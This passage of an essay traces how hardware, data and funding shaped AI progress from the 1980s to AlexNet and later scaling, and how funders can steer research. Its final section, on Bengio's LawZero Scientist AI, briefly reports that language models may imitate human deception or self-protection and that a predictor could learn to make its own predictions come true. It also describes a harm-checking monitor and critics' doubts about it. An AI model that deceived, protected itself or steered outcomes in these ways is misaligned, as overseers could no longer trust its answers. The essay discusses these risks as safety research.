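LeCun's team trained networks with several layers on ordinary processors in 1989, though with tiny images, so Hooker goes too far in writing that this "simply wasn't possible". Nelson Morgan's group built the Ring Array Processor for neural networks that recognise speech, though Hooker lists it among machines designed for logic programming. Bell Labs also made neural network chips, so some people were trying to give neural networks suitable hardware.

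Like Lisp machines and Japan's inference machines, these chips had too small a market to keep up with general-purpose processors. Hooker estimates that developing a new chip today costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years. Video game players eventually paid for chips that happened to suit neural networks. A funder that had chosen neural networks in 1990 could have had such chips sooner only by paying for several generations of them itself.

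### ImageNet and AlexNet

Faster chips would have achieved much less without more examples. LeCun and colleagues give an approximate rule in their 1998 paper for how much worse a trained network does on new examples than on its training examples:

gap ≈ k × (h/P)^α

Here P is the number of training examples, h is the network's capacity (how complicated a pattern it can fit), k is a constant, and α lies between 0.5 and 1. A network with ten times the capacity therefore needs about ten times as many examples to keep the gap the same. With too few examples, it fits details of the training images that do not recur in new ones, which is called overfitting.

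Most collections of labelled photographs had only tens of thousands of images. Fei-Fei Li's group built ImageNet, which grew to more than 15 million images in about 22,000 categories. The group collected pictures from the web and paid people to label them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. From 2010, an annual contest used 1,000 of the categories, with about 1.2 million images for training. A program could name five categories for each test image and was marked wrong if the correct one was not among them.

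AlexNet's error rate in the 2012 contest was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The network had five convolutional layers, three fully connected layers and 60 million weights. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained it for five to six days on two gaming graphics cards. Rectified linear units made training several times faster than the older tanh units. Dropout reduced overfitting, as did training on random crops of each image and their mirror images.

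AlexNet had about 6,000 times as many weights as LeCun's first digit reader, but only about 165 times as many training images. If the number of weights roughly indicates capacity, the rule predicts serious overfitting, and Krizhevsky and colleagues found it when they left out either dropout or the altered images. So better methods made up for part of the shortage of data.

Neural networks had won image contests before AlexNet. Schmidhuber lists four that his group won in 2011 and 2012, including one for reading traffic signs in which their network did better than people. But ImageNet was closer to the problem vision researchers wanted to solve, and AlexNet's lead was too large to ignore. Malik says that both sceptics and believers went back to their laboratories to see whether the result would hold up. Within a year or two they had adapted the network to find objects within a picture as well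 as name them. After 20 years of argument about neural networks, success on a shared test of a narrow task had quickly ended their neglect.

In *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, Karpathy (2022) cannot name any single thing that could have brought AlexNet forward by ten years. He thinks LeCun would have recognised its design and training method in 1989. He gives most of the credit to the thousands of engineers who improved chips and disks, and to those who built image search and Mechanical Turk. Few of them were trying to advance AI, so a change in AI funding would have had little effect on their work.

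### How early could AlexNet have come?

A calculation shows how far computing power limited the date. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI systems, estimates that AlexNet's training took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations. Dividing this by the speed of earlier machines gives these training times:

| Machine | Operations per second | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun's workstation, 1989 | about 250,000 | about 60,000 years |
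| Connection Machine CM-2, 1988 | 2–10 billion | 1.5–7.5 years |
| ASCI Red, 1997 | 1 trillion | 5.5 days |
| AlexNet's two graphics cards, 2012 | about 1 trillion | 5–6 days |

The workstation's speed is an estimate from the number of training steps it completed in three days. The CM-2 was a parallel supercomputer that DARPA helped pay for, and ASCI Red was the fastest computer in the world when it appeared. Two graphics cards that cost about $1,000 in 2012 did roughly as much useful arithmetic per second as a machine that cost tens of millions of dollars 15 years earlier.

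On operations alone, AlexNet was just about possible in the late 1980s and easy in 1997. Several practical problems make both dates too early.

The CM-2 had too little memory to train AlexNet. The network's weights take up about 240 megabytes, and training has to store at least two more numbers for each weight, which brings the total to more than 700 megabytes. In 1988 a CM-2 had at most 512. A version with smaller fully connected layers, which hold most of the weights, might have fitted, but it would still have needed years of training. The training images would also have been hard to store. Uncompressed, they take up about 240 gigabytes, and a PC's hard disk at the time held tens of megabytes.

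ASCI Red had enough memory to train AlexNet, but it reached a trillion operations a second on a benchmark that suited it. AlexNet updates its weights after every 128 images, so thousands of processors would have shared each small batch and spent much of their time passing results to one another. At a tenth of the benchmark speed, training would have taken nearly two months.

Getting such a network right also takes repeated attempts. Krizhevsky and colleagues compared versions with different layers, units and ways of altering the images. Fifty full training runs would have occupied all of ASCI Red for nine months, even at its benchmark speed. The US government had bought that supercomputer to simulate nuclear weapons, and most others of the period also did scientific work, so no AI group could have expected that much time on one.

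Labelled photographs were scarce too, but money could have solved much of this problem. A funder in the 1990s could have hired people to find, scan and label 1.2 million photographs. At ten minutes each, the work would have taken 200,000 hours, or about 100 person-years, which is a twentieth of the effort that went into Cyc. But few people then had reason to believe that a million photographs would make a neural network work, and those who did had no computer powerful enough to prove it.

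If a government had strongly backed neural networks, provided a supercomputer and paid for the photographs, something like AlexNet might have appeared around 2000. The funder would have needed great confidence in a method that was still losing to simpler ones on small collections of images. A smaller change would have been for a few more vision groups to take neural networks seriously when CUDA came out in 2007. The best graphics cards that year were about a quarter as fast as those that trained AlexNet, so a somewhat smaller version would have taken around a month to train. ImageNet did not exist yet, but the web and Mechanical Turk did. The machines were too slow for most of the period from 1986 to 2012, and neglect probably delayed progress by about three to five years, or perhaps ten if one assumes an unusually bold funder.

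## What the cases show together about ideas, hardware, data and money

Slow computers caused most of the long wait for neural networks, and neglect caused a few years of it. The table compares all eight cases to show how typical that was. The "better method" is the one that later did the task best, usually some form of learning from data. The last two columns estimate how the turn to narrow applications affected capability, with a confidence level in brackets. The Fifth Generation project, Cyc and CALO had broader aims than most research of their time, so their rows estimate what AI gained or lost by having so few projects like them.

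| Case | Better method known? | Machines affordable? | Data available? | Other funders? | Narrow capability | General capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert systems | Partly | For rules, yes; for learning, rarely | Rarely | Many companies | Sped (high) | Little effect (low) |
| Fifth Generation | Partly | For logic, yes; for learning, rarely | Rarely | Mostly abroad | Little effect (medium) | Little effect (medium) |
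| Cyc | No | No | Not before the web | Several | Little effect (medium) | Little effect (medium) |
| CALO | Yes | Partly | Partly | Few | Slowed slightly (low) | Little effect (low) |
| Speech and translation | Yes, from the 1970s | By the 1990s | Scarce until projects collected it | IBM and DARPA | Sped (high) | Sped (medium) |
| Chess | Partly | To run, by the mid-1990s; to develop, later | Programs could generate it | Companies and hobbyists | Sped slightly (low) | Little effect (medium) |
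| Self-driving vehicles | For steering, from 1989 | For steering, yes; for full driving, no | Partly | Some, but unsteady | Slowed by a few years (low) | Little effect (medium) |
| Neural networks | Yes, from 1986 | For digits, yes; for photographs, from about 2007 | For digits, yes; for photographs, at a price | Several | Sped (medium) | Little effect (medium) |

The turn clearly affected general capability only in speech and translation, where it helped. The evidence is thinner than the similar answers across cases make it look, because nobody in this period tried a large general project built around learning, which would have been the best test of the critics' claim. The cases also overlap. Carnegie Mellon worked on XCON, speech recognition, chess and self-driving vehicles, and DARPA funded work in most of the eight cases, so one good or bad decision could affect several of them.

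The most common obstacle was a lack of affordable machines, which mattered more for larger tasks. In 1989 a workstation could read digits but was far from powerful enough to recognise objects in photographs. The cases differ more in how they got data. Chess programs could generate their own by playing, while IBM's speech group got its largest collection of text from a lawsuit.

It is hard to find a good idea that had the machines and data it needed and lacked only money. Lane-keeping in the mid-1990s and neural networks for photographs after 2007 come closest. A lack of money probably delayed each by a few years.

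### Thirty years at the same speed

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that AI research "marked time" for thirty years because its programs ran on computers that hardly got faster. From 1960 to 1990, he wrote, computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful, while a typical AI program still had about 1 MIPS (million instructions per second) of computing power.

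| Period | Typical machine in AI research | Approximate price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | a few million dollars | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | a million dollars | just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | about 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

The price for the 1970s comes from Moravec's later *Robot Predictions Evolution*. As computing became cheaper, researchers bought more and cheaper machines rather than faster ones. Military money for AI fell as the Vietnam War ended, and when budgets recovered in the 1980s, more groups shared them. Moravec also blames habit and researchers' belief that the old machines should have been fast enough. After 1990, the power available to each program roughly doubled every year, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998.

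Moravec connects the growth in computer power to the change from rules to learning. At around 10 MIPS, programs that read printed text relied on people's descriptions of letter shapes. Above 100 MIPS, programs appeared that could learn unusual typefaces from examples. A careful programmer can adjust a small program's few settings by hand, but a larger program has too many, so learning becomes the better way to set them. If Moravec is right, part of the change in methods that researchers credit to Pearl, or to disappointment with expert systems, would have happened anyway as computers improved.

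His forecast has also held up fairly well. He expected computers suitable for humanlike robots to arrive in the 2020s, while many experienced AI researchers were talking of centuries. AI did become far more general in the 2020s, though it ran in data centres full of chips, not on the $1,000 machines he had in mind.

Moravec's history is less convincing as an argument that priorities didn't matter. Faster machines existed, and somebody had to decide who could use them. By his figures, a supercomputer in 1990 ran at around 1,000 MIPS, a speed that wasn't available to ordinary AI programs until about 1999. A group with such a machine to itself would have been about nine years ahead in computing power. The exceptions he names, where AI programs did run on the largest computers, are chess, oil exploration and intelligence gathering, all narrow applications with rich sponsors. IBM's speech group,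 with its mainframes and array processors, was in a similar position. For some tasks, the turn gave AI researchers better machines than they would otherwise have had.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of methods that learn by trial and reward, argues more generally in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that AI researchers tend to work as if the available compute will stay the same. They therefore build in what they know about a task, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and eventually a simpler method that uses much more compute overtakes theirs. He says search and learning are the two kinds of method that keep improving as compute grows.

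Sutton thinks choices of method mattered a great deal, though he is often read as saying that only hardware matters. He calls the effort to copy human thinking "a colossal waste" of researchers' time. He hardly discusses whether researchers should aim at general intelligence, and all his main examples are narrow tasks: chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. If he is right, researchers lost little by working on narrow tasks as long as they used search and learning. His criticism applies to the hand-written rules of both XCON and Cyc.

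Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. He argues that human effort in AI has moved into designing networks and labelling data. His main example is the convolutional network, which people designed around their knowledge that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. Brooks also thought that rising costs and slower improvement in chips would make Sutton's approach impractical. That has not happened so far, as companies have kept paying for larger models and the models have kept improving.

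His point about design is stronger, especially for the years when computers were less powerful. Vision transformers, a more recent kind of network, assume much less about images than convolutional networks do. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, note that when Karpathy tried a miniature one with only the compute LeCun had used in 1989, it did badly. Built-in knowledge can replace unavailable compute. A researcher in 1989 who waited for a method that needed less built-in knowledge would have had no results for decades.

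The Fifth Generation project fits Sutton's argument less well. Its researchers relied on a general method, logical search, and built parallel machines to give it far more compute. Cyc's developers took a similar approach with their general theorem prover. In both cases extra speed achieved little because the number of possibilities to search grew exponentially. A method has to improve at a worthwhile rate as compute grows, and few people in 1982 could have predicted which methods would.

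### Measuring a better method

To separate methods from machines, researchers work out how much compute a better method saves. The compute-equivalent gain is the number of times more compute the old method needs to match the new one:

gain = compute the old method needs / compute the new method needs

Tom Davidson and colleagues introduced the measure in 2023. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, apply it to the transformer. On a translation test, the best earlier system they consider took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ operations to train. The basic transformer did at least as well with 3.3 × 10¹⁸:

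7.7 × 10¹⁹ / 3.3 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 23

A laboratory that kept the old design would have needed about 23 times as much compute to match the new one. If the price of compute halves every two years, it would take about nine years for falling prices to make up that difference. Compared with a stronger rival, a larger transformer is about 52 times as efficient.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, had already measured progress in this way. They retrained a series of image-recognition networks and recorded how much compute each one needed to match AlexNet. By 2019 the best network needed 44 times less than AlexNet, because it made 22 times fewer passes through the training images and each pass took half the calculation. Over the same seven years, chips improving at their usual rate would have given an 11-fold gain. Multiplied together, the two gains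 made training to AlexNet's standard nearly 500 times cheaper.

Such figures depend heavily on what researchers choose to compare. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes. If its makers had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have reported a 30-fold gain instead of a 44-fold one. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that a harder or easier target could change the estimated rate of progress about tenfold. They fitted a statistical model to many published vision systems and found that the compute needed for a given result halved every nine months, with an uncertainty range of 4 to 25 months. Better methods accounted for 25% to 70% of the improvement, depending on which two systems they compared. In chess, too, estimates of how much hardware and software contributed vary widely with the method of calculation.

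In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated a similar pace for language models, with better methods cutting the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

### Gains that appear only at scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace that factor of 22,000 to particular inventions. They removed improvements one at a time from a small modern transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7, but because the improvements partly overlapped, together they reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9. Even with generous allowances for untested changes, such as better training data, the total for small models stayed below 100.

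They then trained models of several sizes. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the leading kind of network for text before it, grew with the amount of compute. At an easy target the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much, and at a harder one 29 times. Extended to the largest budgets of 2023, the results give this breakdown:

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the early transformer | 352 |
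| Better balance between size of network and amount of text | 3.7 |
| Other improvements | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

Because the gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues calculate each change's share on a logarithmic scale, where the first two changes account for 88% of the total. Both help mainly in large models. For a model trained with 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain might be only about 20-fold, compared with the roughly 32-fold gain that better chips would have given in ten years.

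The figure of 352 is the least certain. Ho, who led the 2024 estimate, points out in a 2026 Epoch AI article, *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress*, that Gundlach's group trained its LSTMs with less than 10¹⁷ operations and extended the trend by about five powers of ten. He still thinks the argument explains part of what his own estimate measured. His current best guess is that the compute needed for a given result falls tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50.

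Some of this gain comes from data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued that better training text explains most of it. Ho finds the case persuasive but doubts that data explains everything. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea by training each year's published network designs on each year's public text collections. From 2019 to 2025, better text gave a 12-fold saving and better designs a 3.7-fold saving. Their models were small, and they suspect that the new designs were valuable mainly because they made much larger models possible. If data matters this much, the text, recordings and labelled images that narrow projects collected may have contributed more to general AI than a history of algorithms would suggest.

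Sanderson and colleagues call improvements that help mainly at large scale "compute-dependent". They tested such improvements on two small language models of different sizes. The smaller model did worse than the standard design, and the larger one did about as well. Compute-independent improvements helped at both sizes, by a factor of up to 3.5. One compute-dependent idea, the mixture of experts, dates from 1991, in the middle of the AI winter. It sends each input to only a few parts of a network, so the network can be very large without needing much more calculation for each word. Sanderson and colleagues say it helps most in models trained with more than 10²³ operations, which nobody could have afforded in the 1990s.

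These results can also be read another way. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that recent inventions favour large models because AI companies were building them. People have little reason to look for methods they lack the compute to run, and no way to test them. If compute had stayed scarce, researchers might have found more improvements for small models. Researchers in the 1990s did look for methods that suited their machines, and support vector machines were one result.

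### Evidence for the years 1985–2005

None of these measurements shows how fast methods improved during the turn. The smallest amount of compute that Gundlach and colleagues used to fit their main trends, 10¹⁶ operations, is about 150,000 times what LeCun's team used for its first digit reader. A saving in the compute needed to match an existing system, such as AlexNet, which did not exist in 1990, also doesn't explain how a capability first became possible. Hernandez and Brown think new capabilities are probably a larger part of progress than the savings they measured, and Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025), in *GATE*, warn that methods may improve faster at reducing the compute needed for old capabilities than at creating new ones.

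Some older evidence comes from programs that solve optimisation problems, such as planning flight schedules. Hernandez and Brown cite a test of commercial programs over 21 years, ending in about 2012, in which better methods doubled the speed on the same hardware every 13 months. Over the whole period, better methods made the programs several hundred thousand times faster, while faster chips made them about 1,500 times faster. The head of one of the companies ran the test and had an interest in reporting a large gain. Other studies found a smaller difference between the contributions of methods and hardware. Erdil and Besiroglu describe one on SAT solvers, which look for a way to make a logical formula true. In that study, two decades of better methods mattered at least as much as two decades of better hardware. These are narrow programs, many of them with paying customers, and their methods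 improved quickly without enormous computers.

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, model the whole period directly. They use a standard formula from economics:

output = A × compute^0.2 × researchers^0.8

A is a constant that sets the scale. The exponents come from American research firms, where pay makes up about 80% of the value they add. By this formula, doubling the number of researchers raises output by 74%, while doubling compute raises it by only 15%. Compute still contributed a great deal because it grew so fast. If it doubles every two years, it grows 32-fold in a decade, which alone would double output. Counts of AI papers and patents doubled about every ten years.

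Douglas and Verstyuk also find that the AI winters do not stand out from the trend. This is weak evidence that the winters did no harm. Their data have only one point per decade before 2000, so they could easily miss a slump of a few years. They count computer scientists and computers in the whole economy and assume that AI's share of computing stayed constant. Papers and patents are also a poor measure of what AI systems could do. A field with many small computers can publish a great deal while its best program hardly improves, which is roughly how Moravec describes the 1980s.

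### When can anyone recognise a good idea?

For the history of the turn, the most useful result in this research is that a method's advantage can depend on scale. It changes what it means for an idea to be "known". Suppose an old method's error rate halves with every hundredfold increase in compute, while a new method starts out much worse but its error rate falls to a quarter:

| Compute | Old method's errors | New method's errors |
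|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 100 | 10% | 20% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.5% | 1.25% |

A researcher with 100 units of compute drops the new method because it makes twice as many mistakes as the old one. If the same money buys twice as much compute every two years, the two methods will make equally many mistakes about 13 years later. Until then, every fair comparison favours the old method, even though the new one will eventually overtake it. Yearly tests such as DARPA's could make this problem worse, as Bourlard feared, because a team that adopts the new method early will lose to teams that keep the old one.

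Cheap compute therefore largely determines when researchers can recognise a good idea, as well as when they can use it. This supports Hooker's view that sensible people neglected neural networks because of the machines they had. But the table also shows a way round the problem. Someone who tested both methods at 1 unit and again at 100 would see the new one improving much faster and could predict that it would catch up. Researchers could have done this during the turn. Douglas and Verstyuk trace the study of such trends back to 1993, when Corinna Cortes and colleagues at Bell Labs published a paper on the learning curves of trained programs. Few people used such curves to choose between whole approaches, and doing so more often might have saved years with little extra work.

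Narrow tasks also let researchers test methods early. A network could learn to recognize digits of 16 by 16 pixels on a workstation, so LeCun could show that convolution and backpropagation worked more than twenty years before anyone could show it on a large collection of photographs. A project that counted only general intelligence as success would have had no such early evidence. Small, well-chosen tasks probably gave researchers the best evidence they could get in 1989 for methods that need large amounts of data and computing power.

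### Hindsight

People call an idea neglected only if it later succeeds, and few remember the hundreds of unfashionable ideas from 1985 that would have failed. Sutton's examples have the same bias, since he chose contests that search and learning had won. Grace warned of a similar bias in her measurements of progress, because people keep good records of problems on which progress is fast. Progress on the average problem is probably slower.

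The cost of catching a missed chance therefore includes the cost of the other bets that would have failed. Suppose ten unpopular approaches looked equally promising in 1990, and a proper test of each would have cost $20 million. To be sure of finding the one that worked, a funder would have had to spend $200 million, about as much as Cyc cost in forty years. Japan's government did make a large, long-term bet on an approach outside the mainstream, but it chose logic programming, which was not the approach that later succeeded.

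It is fairer to judge researchers by the evidence they had at the time. By that standard, ignoring statistical methods for speech after 1984 was a mistake, because IBM had a working system. It was reasonable in 1990 to doubt that neural networks could recognise objects in photographs. Leaving neural networks out of textbooks was harder to defend, because covering them would have taken only a few pages and LeCun's network was already reading ZIP codes.

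### Would someone else have found it?

A funder's mistake may do little harm if other people are close to the same discovery, as they were in several of these cases. Researchers arrived at backpropagation from at least three starting points between 1970 and 1986. James Baker at Carnegie Mellon and Jelinek's group at IBM both took up statistical speech recognition in the early 1970s. Groups at Stanford, Lugano and Toronto began using graphics chips within a few years of each other. Without the Toronto group, another team would probably have produced something like AlexNet a year or two later.

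Repeated discovery can also be a sign of waste. Linnainmaa published backpropagation in 1970, and 16 years passed before Rumelhart's group made it widely known. A second discoverer keeps an idea from being lost, but the field may wait a long time for one. The discoveries were also not always independent. The Bakers joined IBM in the 1970s, so a cut at one laboratory could have weakened the other.

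The people who built large shared datasets were harder to replace. A new method brings its inventor credit and gives a company an advantage, but whoever pays for a public dataset bears the whole cost and shares the benefit with rivals. This was true of ImageNet and of the national collection of language data that Jelinek requested from DARPA. If either had failed to find support, it is much less clear who would have stepped in.

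## How far research priorities can steer AI

Some researchers now want governments and companies to favour AI that is narrower than today's leading systems, or less able to act on its own. Funders tried to change AI's course several times between the 1970s and the 2000s, and the results give some idea of what this new effort could achieve.

### What each lever did

| Lever | Main examples | Effect on direction | Effect on speed |
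|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | DARPA's contracts for expert systems and for IBM's translation work | Strong while the money lasted | Large if a working method existed, otherwise small |
| Cuts | DARPA's speech program in 1976 and its land vehicle in 1988 | Weak where others carried on | Probably a few years' delay at most |
| Shared tests | Speech from 1987, ImageNet from 2010 | Strong, because teams moved to the method that scored best | Probably large |
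| Prizes | DARPA's vehicle races | Brought in new people but left the method open | Perhaps a few years gained |
| Access to machines | DARPA's chip-making service | Widened the range of designs | Large for chips, indirect for AI |
| Support for dissenters | CIFAR's neural network programme | Helped keep an unpopular method alive | Modest |

These judgements are rough, because several influences were usually acting at once. Shared tests were the most reliable way to redirect researchers, but a funder who sets a test chooses only the task, and the method that scores best then gains favour. A grant lets the funder choose the method too, at the risk of choosing the wrong one.

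DARPA's chip-making service, MOSIS, avoided that risk because DARPA did not have to guess which designs would matter. Researchers and students emailed their designs and got working chips back within two months for a few hundred dollars, because MOSIS made many designs in one batch. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history of Strategic Computing, reports that the service handled 1,880 projects in 1989, its busiest year. Its users included designers of an early graphics chip and of RISC processors, the type that caught up with Japan's inference machines.

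### Forcing a direction and stopping one

The cases suggest that funders could speed up research that was ready to advance, but could not force progress where it wasn't or end work that others would pay for. Strategic Computing, which cost about $1 billion over ten years, provides evidence for the first two claims. DARPA wanted a general-purpose expert system for all the program's applications, with 30,000 rules, 12,000 of them applied each second. Existing systems held about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. Computers became much faster during the program, but the expert systems did not grow to match. Nobody found a practical way to write down a person's knowledge on that scale, and rules worked poorly for images and sound. The program also funded statistical speech recognition, which already worked at IBM, and got quick results. Schwartz, who preferred technology push (funding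 what looks ripe) to demand pull (funding what a chosen application needs), was ending the main expert-system contracts by 1987.

A research direction's readiness can be judged more fairly without hindsight, by checking whether a small version already works and improves with more data or computing power. IBM's speech system would have passed this test in 1984, and ALVINN would have passed it for steering in 1989. The general-purpose expert system would have failed, because XCON had become harder to maintain as it grew.

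Funders could sometimes make a research direction viable by paying for what it lacked. For speech and translation, they paid for a national collection of language data. This worked because money could buy the data, but in 1990 no AI funder could have bought the computing power that AlexNet needed.

Funding cuts rarely ended a line of research. IBM continued working on speech recognition after DARPA stopped funding it, and NavLab continued after the Autonomous Land Vehicle project ended. Britain's Science Research Council did more damage when it withdrew money from Edinburgh, because British researchers had few other sources of funding, but American laboratories continued their work.

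*ARPA and SCI* concludes that an agency with a small share of the world's research money cannot change much on average, and does best to "surf", exploiting technologies as they mature and filling gaps that others have left. There are some large exceptions, however. The review credits DARPA's vehicle races with the existence of Waymo, which is plausible given how many of the company's early engineers had taken part. It also mentions DART, a program that planned military transport for the 1991 Gulf War. DARPA's director said that DART had repaid thirty years of AI funding within months. He had an interest in defending the agency's spending, and a large saving on transport is weak evidence that AI's direction changed.

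### Why an early choice can last

Economic theory suggests why early choices might matter more than this record indicates. Paul David argued in 1985 that the QWERTY keyboard survived because typists had learned it and offices had bought machines to suit them. He called this path dependence, meaning that early and partly accidental choices shape what people use long after the original reasons have gone. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis later disputed the evidence that rival keyboards were better. QWERTY may therefore be a poor example of harm, but the theory does not depend on that example.

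W. Brian Arthur turned the idea into a model in 1989. Suppose some users prefer technology A and others prefer B, and everyone gains from choosing what many people already use. For someone who prefers A, the two payoffs are:

payoff from A = a + r × (number of A users)

payoff from B = b + r × (number of B users)

Here a is larger than b, and r is the benefit from each earlier user. This person switches to B once B's lead in users exceeds (a − b)/r. If a is 10, b is 8 and r is 0.1, the switch happens once B is more than 20 users ahead. From then on both groups choose B and its lead keeps growing, which Arthur calls lock-in. If people arrive in random order, one technology eventually gets far enough ahead for this to happen, and which one depends on chance.

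AI research has similar feedback. Students learn the methods their teachers use, and programmers write tools for the methods that students know. Hooker's "hardware lottery" extends this feedback to chips. But Arthur's a and b stay fixed, whereas growing computing power kept raising the value of learning methods relative to hand-written rules. If rules have 50 more users and r is 0.1, their head start is worth 5 points, and newcomers choose learning once it is more than 5 points better in itself. Symbolic AI lost its position in roughly this way, though lock-in delayed the change by years.

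Daron Acemoglu's work on the direction of innovation explains why a leading technology tends to stay ahead and how a funder might change that. Companies direct research towards large markets and towards fields where existing knowledge makes further progress easier. In 2012 Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion, Leonardo Bursztyn and David Hémous applied this to energy. In their model, a carbon tax and temporary subsidies for clean research can redirect innovation, and once clean technology has caught up, companies keep improving it for profit. The result depends on clean and dirty technologies being good substitutes. This condition is hard to meet for narrow AI, because a translation program cannot replace a general assistant.

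Differential technology development aims, more modestly, to make protective technologies arrive before dangerous ones. Nick Bostrom proposed the principle in the early 2000s. *Differential technology development* (2022), by Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues, distinguishes technologies that defend against a danger from those that make a dangerous technology safer and those that replace it with something less risky. They give low-emission energy as an example of the principle at work. The principle requires people to foresee roughly what a technology will do and to change when it arrives relative to others. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible, even when a harmful technology is already spreading. In *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), the peer-reviewed version, they also consider halting risky technologies altogether.

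AI's history supports the claim about timing better than the claim about foresight. Good decisions could probably have brought some capabilities forward by a few years. Those years could matter a great deal if a defence has to be ready before an attack, though they hardly matter over a century. Foresight was poor, as IBM's work on word prediction showed.

### The completion conjecture

One counterargument is that research priorities cannot decide which technologies people eventually have. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) calls this the technological completion conjecture, which holds that as long as research does not effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. A neglected capability may arrive by an indirect route, or general progress may make it so easy that "even a tiny effort" is enough. AlexNet fits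 the second case, because by 2012 three people with two gaming graphics cards could do what would have required a supercomputer in the 1990s.

Bostrom treats this as a conjecture and explains how it could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve with any amount of effort, or people might never develop a technology they could have. A few decades of AI history cannot rule out either possibility.

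Bostrom's conjecture also allows more steering than its name suggests. He accepts that funding can bring a capability forward and adds that the consequences may depend on the order in which technologies arrive, so the conjecture is compatible with differential technology development. It mainly challenges the hope that general AI will never exist because researchers chose other work. In the short run, rival funders are the more practical obstacle to steering, since they can take up a neglected direction long before it becomes easy.

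### Scientist AI

The neural network researcher Yoshua Bengio wants to replace the way companies train AI models. He founded the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to develop what he calls Scientist AI. Its core is a predictor that estimates the probability that a statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the predictor might give a probability of 0.05 for rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030.

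LawZero plans to use much the same raw data as other developers but to label it differently. It will treat verified measurements, mathematical proofs and the outputs of computer programs as facts, and everything else only as something somebody said. If many people write that the Earth is flat, LawZero's predictor has to explain why they wrote it and separately estimate whether it is true. An ordinary language model learns to imitate what people write, and it may also imitate their wish to deceive or protect themselves.

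LawZero also wants training to ignore the effects of the predictor's answers. A footballer who predicts that his team will lose can make himself right by playing badly. A system that learned from the results of its own predictions might similarly learn to make them come true, so LawZero scores its predictor only against a fixed set of data.

Before releasing an answer, a separate program uses the predictor to estimate how likely the answer is to cause harm, compared with giving no answer. Suppose a user asks whether certain steps will produce five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor might estimate a 55% chance that they will, but also a 30% chance that saying so would lead to harm, so the program would withhold the answer. The program could check actions proposed by another company's AI agent in the same way, and LawZero wants to offer this use first.

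In July 2026 LawZero published a mathematical argument that this kind of training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To do serious harm, the predictor would have to mislead people consistently across many questions, and nothing in the training rewards that. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) acknowledges that the argument rests on assumptions and does not cover deliberate misuse, occasional honest mistakes or larger agents that use the predictor.

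LawZero's funding has grown quickly from a small base. The laboratory started with 15 staff and $30 million, enough for about 18 months (SiliconANGLE, *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab*, 2025). By February 2026 it planned to grow to more than 200 people (Hemmadi, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*, 2026). In September it announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany (LawZero, 2026), which will pay for a Berlin office and dedicated computers in Canada (BetaKit, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, 2026). The full amount, a little over US$200 million, is about what Cyc cost.

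Bengio told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that hundreds of millions would still be "peanuts" next to the leading companies' resources. He hopes the money will pay for a demonstration that persuades those companies to spend the billions needed for a full-sized model. LawZero can train small models from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. It can also retrain a large existing model, which is cheaper but loses the mathematical guarantee. This plan resembles the strategy in Acemoglu's model, in which public money supports a technology only until companies want it for themselves.

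Critics doubt that one can separate predicting from acting so neatly. In a LessWrong forum discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the paper in which Bengio's group proposed Scientist AI, one commenter noted that a program that only grades chess moves becomes a player if someone makes the move it grades highest. Another replied that training still matters, because a system rewarded for long-term outcomes in the world is more likely to become a dangerous agent than one scored only on its answers. That seems right, but it only shows that the second kind of system is less risky, not that it is safe.

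*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises a second objection, that a system that cannot act will fall behind those that can, because finding out what causes what often requires experiments. Bengio answers that the predictor can work out which experiments would be most informative and can learn from records of what other agents did. He even expects it to reason better than ordinary models. LawZero's comparisons should show whether he is right at small scale, though a method's advantage can change as models grow.

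Bengio, too, now plans to build agents, because customers want them. He intends to do this by asking the predictor which actions would achieve a goal safely. If this works, Scientist AI, which began as an alternative to general, capable agents, will become a different way of making them.

### Tool AI and shared priorities

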